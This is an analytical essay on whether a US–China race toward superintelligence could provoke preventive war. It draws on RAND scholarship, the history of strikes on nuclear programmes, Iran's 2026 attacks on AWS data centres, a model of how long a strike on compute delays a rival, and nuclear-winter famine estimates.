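Such errors are easier to make with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

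Fearon sees a possible benefit in the same uncertainty. A commander who suspects that hackers are inside his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, including an attack. But this keeps the peace only if both sides have similar doubts.

Fearon's better reply is that a state worried about its deterrent can repair it. Doing so is usually much less dangerous than starting a nuclear war to protect it. In the 1950s American strategists feared that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. The United States kept some bombers in the air and sent missiles to sea in submarines rather than attack the Soviet Union.

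Measures that make a deliberate attack less attractive can also make an accidental war more likely. Fearon mentions missiles that need no contact with their owners after launch, but these could not be called back. Rendall and colleagues fear that weaker states will hand launch decisions to machines, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is less likely than one that two frightened governments stumble into during a crisis.

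In the same RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far ahead a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, and racing states have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

### Whether leaders take superintelligence seriously

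Rendall and colleagues give one reason to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over superintelligence: policymakers have no concrete evidence or experience of it and "are likely to dismiss it as science fiction". Rendall and colleagues still think leaders might risk such a war if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

History gives this claim mixed support. Leaders do sometimes act on a theoretical weapon. Franklin Roosevelt spent about $2 billion on an atomic bomb before anyone had built one, and the Allies sabotaged a heavy-water plant in Norway to hinder a German bomb. But those countries were already at war, so the sabotage could not start one. Rendall and his co-authors also point out that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But John F. Kennedy had photographs of those missiles and everyone knew what missiles could do, whereas nobody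 can photograph an intelligence explosion.

By autumn 2026 the American government, at least, had begun to take superintelligence seriously. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*). Two days later the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*).

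Using the word does not mean expecting a machine that could subjugate China. The accord is voluntary and relies on companies' internal controls and outside auditors, which would be a strange response to a mortal danger only months away. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is closer to the belief that the RAND researchers consider dangerous. But his government has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if Trump took the slogan literally, because the chips could help China win.

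There is less evidence about China. Rendall and his co-authors do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, or obvious public signs that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This fits the reports Mazarr relies on, in which Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and think that China's freely available models, though less powerful, will win it lasting influence abroad.

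Some evidence points the other way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, even though DeepMind was a British laboratory owned by an American company and its program could only play Go. If they saw American power in a Go program, they might see much more of it in a system that automated research, whoever controlled it. Mueller mentions the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private company.

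The September talks do little to settle this. China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, although Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the American term. Experts and official statements also may not show what Xi Jinping thinks.

Rendall and his co-authors are probably right that disbelief makes war less likely today, though they overstate how far American leaders dismiss the subject. Disbelief is also poor protection against a future war. Rendall and his co-authors expect leaders to be sceptical because concrete evidence is lacking, so the scepticism should fade as the evidence arrives, which is also when a rival would have most to fear.

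### Promises of restraint

If leaders do come to believe in superintelligence, America could try to convince its rivals that it would not use the technology against them. Patell and Guest examine how it might promise not to "trample" them, meaning to threaten the survival of their states. They stress that such a promise would be in America's own interest, since even a war it won would do the country enormous harm. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that would keep the peace over ones better at winning a nuclear war.

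Patell and Guest give two reasons why the commitment problem makes any such promise hard to believe. The first, which they call the "power shift" problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain America today may be trivial once it has superintelligence. Suppose America would lose 5 units of value in trade and allies by breaking its word. That would restrain it if it could gain 2 by trampling China, but not if superintelligence raised the gain to 50. The second reason is that the penalty itself might shrink. Other countries might be too weak to impose it, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they had benefited.

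The "type shift" problem is that a state's intentions can change. New officials take over, and power can corrupt those who stay. Chinese leaders might believe an American president was sincere but still expect dominance to change him. His past conduct would not reassure them much, because nobody has ever held that kind of power.

Patell and Guest therefore look beyond promises to what they call "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. They also consider building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, using hardware to keep the systems from having certain abilities, and changing who in government may use the systems and how. Their more speculative ideas include systems that would lose their abilities automatically. All of these would be most useful if China could check them. China would have to know that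 America had no second copy of the AI without the restrictions, and that nobody could retrain the first.

Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure of the danger. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that America is about to gain one, or that it would use one to trample others. In the earlier example, a state that would lose 2 by going to war attacked if it put the chance of losing everything above about 26 per cent. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that America will get it if so, and an 80 per cent chance that America would then trample them. Multiplying these gives 29 per cent, so China would attack. If America persuaded them to lower the last figure to 70 per cent, the product would fall to 25 per cent and China would not attack.

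If Chinese leaders were certain that America was about to gain a decisive advantage, that last figure would have to fall from 80 per cent to about 26. Restraint therefore works best while the danger still seems remote, so America would do well to start early. The effect might also need to last only until China caught up or found another source of strength.

A small provocation can undo efforts to reassure a rival. Mueller warns that foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and trust actions more than words. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", a phrase Chinese officials are more likely to remember than a pledge of restraint.

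### Mutual assurance and resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM a "Resilient Equilibrium". It includes the promise not to attack, the protected data centres and the effort to keep up in AI. America would also watch Chinese AI more closely and make its whole society harder to damage. It would keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The two countries could begin by cooperating against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. They could do this through the new dialogue.

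The parts of this plan do not fit together easily. To Beijing, closer spying, heavy investment in AI and better-protected data centres would look much like preparations to win a race. Mazarr is right that a country confident of keeping up has less reason to strike, but America and China may disagree about what keeping up means. If each wants a small lead for safety, at least one will always feel behind. He also concedes that leaders who come to expect sudden advantages may be tempted to attack, even if he is right that progress will be gradual.

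Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy requires less trust and is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They intend it to work however quickly AGI arrives, which is a considerable advantage because most other plans depend on a forecast. The RAND passages that Clark quotes likewise recommend dispersed, well-protected data centres.

Mueller himself identifies the main weaknesses of this approach in his 2025 chapter. America would have to pay for most of the protection in advance, and some of it would slow AI development. The companies most eager to reach AGI first would object to that most. An attacker could also look for whatever remained exposed, such as chip factories, power lines or the researchers themselves.

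Threats of retaliation could fill some of the gaps, but only if America knew whom to punish. It would certainly trace an air raid, but it might never find out who had corrupted a model or bribed an engineer. A threat to retaliate in kind might not deter a country already losing the race, since that country would be giving up a weak programme to destroy a strong one.

Resilience can also work against reassurance. Mueller lists deliberately leaving AI facilities open to attack as one way to calm a rival, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. America cannot both expose a data centre to reassure China and bury it to discourage a strike. Burying it would also make it safer for America to seek dominance.

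Mueller adds that good defences discourage an attack only if attempting one is expensive. An air raid on America or China would cost the attacker a great deal even if it failed, whereas a team of hackers costs very little and can try again the next week.

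## Whether attacks have stopped weapons programmes and could stop AI

Several governments have had to decide whether to bomb a rival's nuclear weapons programme because they expected to be worse off if it succeeded. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons, the earliest in 1942 and all before the 2025 bombing of Iran. It also lists attacks that governments planned and then called off. These matter just as much, because looking only at the bombings would suggest that states always bomb the programmes they fear.

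### Attacks that governments decided against

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until August 1949, so during that time it could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation. In 1945 and 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that America should propose an international authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons and use its advantage to press the Soviet Union to join, if necessary by threatening war. He expected Stalin to give in, but accepted that America would have to be willing to carry out the threat. In a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, he said the alternatives were a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. In the early 1950s he denied that he had ever favoured a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had and said he did not regret it.

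Russell's plan resembles the treaty that opponents of superintelligence have drafted. Both start with international control and threaten force against those who refuse it. But his list of alternatives did not include the outcome in which the Soviet Union got the bomb and neither a nuclear war nor submission followed. That has been the outcome for 77 years, though luck may have played a part, since Washington and Moscow came close to war in 1962. A government that followed Russell's reasoning to the end would have gone to war to prevent a nuclear war that has not happened.

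American officials debated the same idea and rejected it. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC-68 concluded that America's atomic bombs would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. That August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that Americans should become "aggressors for peace", and Harry Truman's government disavowed the speech. The Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week. Dwight Eisenhower's government formally ruled out preventive war in 1954.

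America would also have struggled to time an attack. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month. A president who planned to strike at the last safe moment would have been years too late, even though the CIA knew what kind of weapon to look for and that it could be built.

John F. Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, his government's options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help to stop China or tolerate an American attack, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, and that bombing would probably only delay it. In September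 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one on 16 October.

American analysts had expected the bomb to contain plutonium, but it contained enriched uranium, which is made in a different kind of plant. An attack based on their judgement might have destroyed the wrong buildings. Their worst fears about China's behaviour were also mistaken, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

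Other governments came closer to attacking. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the North Korean crisis of 1994, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". They negotiated instead, and the resulting deal froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, a delay that few bombing campaigns have clearly matched. However, North Korea worked secretly on uranium during that time and tested a bomb in 2006.

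### Attacks that governments carried out

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because Israeli leaders believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make nuclear bombs and then drop them on Israel. Iranian aircraft had already attacked the reactor in September 1980 but did little damage. The Israeli raid destroyed it and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had supplied the reactor, never rebuilt it.

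It is less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Osirak was open to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, and French technicians worked there, so Iraq could not easily have made plutonium in secret. After the raid, Saddam put far more money and people into a hidden programme to enrich uranium. When America bombed Iraq ten years later, it missed some nuclear facilities because it did not know where they were, or that they existed. Sceptics say the raid replaced a programme Israel could watch with a hidden one. Defenders reply that a working reactor would have given Saddam a second route to the bomb.

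Israel's attack on Syria's al Kibar reactor in September 2007 is the best example of a success. Syria was building the reactor secretly with North Korean help and had not yet switched it on. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected a severe political reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel then carried out the attack, and Syria bulldozed the remains to hide what they had been. Few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria could not easily complain because it had denied having a reactor. Syria had not rebuilt it when civil war broke out in 2011.

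Iran was a much harder target, with several enrichment plants, some of them deep underground. Israel bombed it for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined in by bombing the best-protected sites. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. Donald Trump said the bombs had obliterated them. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had delayed the nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years.

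The argument continued because nobody outside Iran could find the uranium. Before the attack, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further to about 90 per cent. WSLS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the UN's nuclear agency could no longer say how large the stockpile was or where it was, because Iran had kept inspectors out of every site Israel and America had bombed.

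The bombing also left the attackers with less information about Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026, according to Al-Monitor, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, little more than eight months after the first campaign ended, and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. They said that destroying the nuclear programme was a main objective (Financial Express, *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*). In August, experts interviewed for Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought that important sites were badly damaged but that Iran might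 still have enough uranium for ten bombs. By November, Trump was saying that he needed no nuclear deal, and Iranian officials were refusing to send the uranium abroad (International Business Times, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant*, 2026). Iran had not tested a bomb, but without inspections any estimate of how long the attacks had delayed its programme was largely guesswork.

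The most systematic study of such delays, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), predates the attacks on Iran. It examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime raids delayed their targets' programmes only modestly. Wartime raids did worse, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. The raids that worked best came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gave the attacker the least justification. Similarly, a government that waited until superintelligence was plainly near would have a stronger legal case for attacking an AI programme, but fewer targets left whose destruction would help.

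### Which states attack, and whom

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests found that such cases were more likely when the two countries had previously fought a violent conflict, when the country building the bomb had a highly autocratic government, and when the two countries' foreign policies differed greatly. Surprisingly, neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

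Fox and colleagues later reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that the list of cases is complete or that the statistical model is right.

The result about retaliation conflicts with some of the cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that America held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. The conflict may arise partly because the study groups actual attacks with ones that governments only considered. Kennedy's planning against China can then count as evidence that states are willing to strike, even though America did not. A study that separated the two might find that fear of retaliation has the most effect when a leader has to decide whether to order an attack.

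More importantly, the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, unlike the countries in the study. Fuhrmann found a few cases in which governments considered raiding a nuclear-armed state. Some prominent Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The Soviet Union considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites during their 1969 border conflict but did not attack, even though China had only a small arsenal and few means of reaching Moscow. After the Osirak raid, Libya looked for partners to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor and found none. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed by a long way, but it was already at war with the United States and trying to draw Israel in.

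No country has bombed a nuclear power in peacetime to stop it from building a weapon. Armed conflicts in general follow a similar pattern, according to research summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative. A state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to building a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried. China and the United States already have nuclear weapons, so they would have this protection from the start of any race to superintelligence.

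Nuclear weapons don't completely protect a country from attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it probably had nuclear weapons, to recover territory they had lost six years earlier. They kept their aims limited, and a government that wanted only to destroy a few data centres might hope that its victim would also consider the attack too small to justify a nuclear response. But there have been only a few nuclear-armed countries and a handful of crises, so the record is weak evidence of how leaders would behave if they expected a rival to dominate the world.

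### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iran bombed several data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Iran was retaliating against the American and Israeli attack on its territory, not trying to stop superintelligence. It also hit American bases, as well as airports, hotels and oil and gas installations in the Gulf. The strikes are still useful evidence of how bombing affects data centres.

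Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, also damaged it. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones" with separate power, cooling and network connections, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. The Bahrain region lost one zone. The UAE region has three zones, and Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of them at once, more than the design could handle.

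The drones damaged the structures and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, local firefighters shut off both the mains power and the generators, and about 60 AWS services failed or were disrupted. Several of the UAE's largest banks reported problems, as did two payments firms and the ride and delivery company Careem. AWS told customers to move their work to other parts of the world. It did not say whether anyone had been hurt.

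Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS did work there for the American military. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that the Iranian news agency Fars described the aim a little differently, as finding out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence activities. AWS refused to comment. The American military does use AWS, and several news organisations had reported that it used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran. Nobody has shown that any of this work took place in the buildings Iran hit.

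RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute, doubts that Iran knew either. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies and disrupt ordinary life. Cloud providers do not publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's work runs, and the work can move between countries within minutes. A government that wanted to stop a particular AI model might therefore not know which building to hit. The secrecy also makes such attacks hard to justify legally. A data centre that serves only civilians is not a lawful target, and one that also serves soldiers is lawful only if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. An attacker cannot judge that without knowing who the customers are.

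On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, and said that American technology and AI firms were "the main element in designing and tracking terror targets". They told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. The next day Iran hit AWS in Bahrain again, as News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026) reports. Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the authorities there denied it. In July the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's main facility in Bahrain in revenge for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found nothing on AWS's public status page to confirm this.

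By then AWS's whole Bahrain region had gone offline. A second zone there had failed in April. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE's three zones. It was still replacing equipment in the UAE and trying to recover the other two zones. AWS promised further news about Bahrain in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

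A few cheap drones put a group of expensive data centres out of action for more than six months. But most customers had moved their data elsewhere before the losses became permanent, and Amazon's overall business barely slowed. The company plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A company with data centres on several continents can lose those in one region and keep operating.

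The Gulf sites were also unusually exposed because they were within easy range of a country that was already under heavy attack and had little reason left to hold back. A strike on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would have to reach much further into the territory of a country that, unlike Bahrain and the UAE, has nuclear weapons. Owners are also adapting. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the UAE is reconsidering the design of a huge AI campus and may spread it over several sites or put parts of it underground.

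### What an attacker could destroy

A nuclear programme depends on a few rare materials and specialised plants. Germany's wartime programme needed heavy water from a single factory in Norway, and Iraq and Syria each had one essential reactor when Israel attacked. Advanced chip manufacturing is a similar bottleneck for AI, but most other parts of an AI programme are more common or easier to copy. The table gives rough replacement times in peacetime.

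| Part of the programme | Could an attack destroy it? | How long would replacement take? |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centres** | Yes. They are large, easy to find and hard to move. | From several months to about two years, if chips and power are available |
| **Chip factories** | Yes. Only a few in the world make the most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan. | Several years |
| **Power supply** | Yes, though backup generators can keep a site going for a while. | Days for minor damage, up to several years for the largest equipment |
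| **Staff** | Only by killing people, many of whom work for rival firms or live abroad. | Years to train an expert, but much less to hire one |
| **Model files** | Only if the attacker finds every copy. | Hours, from a backup |
| **Knowledge of methods** | No. Much of it is public, and thousands of people know the rest. | None needed |

Data centres can be built much faster than chip factories. Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first large AI data centre in Memphis in about four months in 2024, inside an existing factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first advanced chip plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there only in late 2024, even though it had ample money and was not under attack. Such plants also depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make.

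An attack on chip factories would do the most lasting harm to a rival's AI programme, but it would be very hard to limit the harm to that programme. Phones, cars and weapons need advanced chips, and the attacker's own AI industry would probably need them too. Bombing the factories in Taiwan would also mean attacking a third party that both China and the United States care about for other reasons.

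Killing scientists has not ended a weapons programme. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, yet it still considered the programme dangerous enough to attack again eight months later. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, and their methods spread as staff change jobs and publish papers.

A finished model is the hardest thing to destroy. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, would be a two-terabyte file, small enough for a portable drive that costs a few hundred dollars. The nearest nuclear equivalent is Iran's missing uranium, which holds years of work in a form small enough to hide. Unlike uranium, the file can be copied easily. The owner would still need chips to run the model, so destroying data centres would limit how many copies could work at once. If the model could already design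 better AI, the attack would have come too late to prevent that breakthrough, though it could still slow down what followed.

### How much time a strike might gain

Suppose a country's AI compute has been growing by a factor of *g* each year, and a strike destroys a share *f* of it, leaving 1 − *f*. If growth resumes at the same rate, compute returns to its level before the strike after *T* years, where (1 − *f*) × *g*^*T* = 1. The delay in years is therefore *T* = ln(1/(1 − *f*))/ln *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

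If compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and the strike destroyed 80 per cent of it, the delay would be about 1.8 years (ln 5 / ln 2.5). If the strike destroyed half, the delay would be about nine months. To add each further nine months or so, the attacker would have to destroy half of what is left, and the last few sites are likely to be the best hidden and best defended.

The formula assumes that the supply of new chips falls in proportion to the damage. This is reasonable if the strike also hits the factories or frightens off investors. But undamaged factories would go on producing as many chips as before. If the country had 100 units of compute and was due to add 150 over the next year, losing 80 would leave it with 20, but it would have 170 by the end of the year, provided it had somewhere to put the new chips. The table compares the two cases for 2.5-fold growth.

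| Share of compute destroyed | Time to regain the old level if growth resumes at the same rate | Time to regain it if chip deliveries continue as planned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 5 months |
| 80% | 21 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 8 months |

In the last column, the damage also matters less over time. After two years the country would have 545 units instead of the 625 it would have had without the strike, which puts it about eight weeks behind. An attacker who destroys four-fifths of a rival's compute but leaves the chip factories alone might therefore have gained little two years later.

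Several other things could shorten the delay. A government could take computing power from ordinary customers and give it to researchers. If the most advanced research used only a fifth of the country's computing power before the strike, the surviving fifth would be enough to continue it at full speed. Better algorithms would also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, by an estimated two-thirds a year. At that rate, 2.5-fold yearly growth in chips has the effect of 7.5-fold growth, and the delay from losing 80 per cent shrinks from 1.8 years to 0.8. An attack might also persuade a hesitant government to treat AI as a national emergency, much as the Osirak raid seems to have persuaded Saddam to spend more on a bomb.

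Recovery could also take longer for other reasons. Amazon had not restored its Bahrain region after six months, and had not said when it would. Owners who expect another attack may bury or disperse their buildings, which is slow and expensive, and insurers may refuse to cover them. If a strike destroyed 80 per cent of a country's capacity and growth then fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the country would need about four years to return to its old level. Recovery from a war that closed Taiwan's chip factories could take longer than any of these figures suggest, but such a war would hold back nearly everyone's AI.

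Gaining nine months could decide a race, but only if the attacker's own programme survives. If the rival retaliates and destroys the same share of the attacker's compute, both programmes are delayed by about the same amount and the rival keeps its lead. Only a government that mainly feared losing control of AI would benefit from that, and it would still have to use the time to reduce that risk.

Without an agreement, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly. On the figures above, it would have to destroy 80 per cent of the rival's compute about every 21 months to keep that compute from ever exceeding its present level, or much more often if the chip factories kept working. Israel and the United States fought their second campaign against Iran within nine months of the first, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in either campaign.

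## Twentieth-century war deaths and arsenals, and what they predict

Bullets, shells, bombs, hunger, disease and murder killed nearly everyone who died in the wars of the twentieth century. Artillery caused most of the battlefield casualties of the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany murdered about six million Jews. It also killed around three million Soviet prisoners of war, mostly by starving them and exposing them to cold and disease. Famine killed two to three million people in wartime Bengal, far from most of the fighting. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

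Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons killed less than 1 per cent as many people in the twentieth century as the two world wars did. Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s killed perhaps 30,000 people. The atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 by the end of 1945. Japan also spread plague and cholera in China, where estimates of the dead run from tens of thousands to about 400,000. The highest of these figures add up to roughly 700,000, while the middle estimates for the two world wars in Cirillo and Taleb (2015), *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, total 88 million. Nazi gas chambers killed perhaps three million more people. Those deaths were mass murder of prisoners rather than a use of weapons in battle, but including them would raise the figure only to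 about 4 per cent.

A war can therefore be extremely deadly without new weapons if it lasts for years and governments want to kill civilians or are willing to let them starve. Even in bombing, the difference between old and new weapons was smaller than people often think. Ordinary incendiary bombs killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

### The nuclear arsenals

The Cold War left behind weapons that could have killed far more people. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports that the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by the beginning of 2026 (it also gives 12,321). Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s.

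About 9,745 of the remaining warheads are in military stockpiles, and the rest are awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, gives the same stockpile figure. The total is falling only because America and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China has about 620 warheads, and the American Defense Department expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030.

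### Famine after a nuclear war

The smoke from a nuclear war might kill more people than the explosions. Xia and colleagues (2022) projected that 260 million to 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a nuclear war, depending on its size and how people responded. Researchers still use this range. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that extra deaths from skin cancer would be few by comparison.

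In this account, bombed cities burn in firestorms that send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot, which rises further, spreads around the world and dims the sun for years. Crops fail in the cold. Xia and colleagues used climate model results in crop and fishery models to estimate how many people each country could feed. They assumed that countries stopped trading food, that stored food ran out in the first year, and that people ate half the grain now fed to livestock. The table gives three of their six scenarios. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

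| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India and Pakistan, smaller** | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| **India and Pakistan, larger** | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| **United States and Russia, with attacks on five other countries** | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

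If the last row is right, the arsenals of the twentieth century could have killed billions. That estimate is for a war with 4,400 warheads, about a sixteenth of the number that existed in 1986. Even without a famine, the 360 million direct deaths would exceed the 300 million people who de Garis thinks died for political reasons in the twentieth century. A war over AI could therefore be the deadliest in history even if it used no weapons that AI had helped invent.

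Critics mainly dispute how much soot the fires would lift high enough. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from the smaller war between India and Pakistan (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removes it, and there was no nuclear winter. When they started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, the effects were similar to those in earlier studies, so the two sides largely agree about what soot does to the climate once it is that high.

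Researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depends on how much fuel there is to burn. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), simulated fires that consumed 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre had no effect on the average global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre and a hundred firestorms at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

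Both studies cover only the smallest war in the table. The largest involves 44 times as many bombs, each nearly seven times as powerful, so neither study refutes the estimate of five billion. But they give good reason to doubt that modellers can assume how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

A committee of American scientists reviewed the subject in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) but ran no models of its own. It was most uncertain about how cities would burn and how people would behave afterwards. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the 1940s, and nobody understands well how rubble burns. The committee also thought governments were more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. If the amount of soot is proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000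 would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than in the war that leaves 2.5 billion people without food. The actual amount would probably be lower, because many warheads would hit missile silos and military bases, where there is less to burn.

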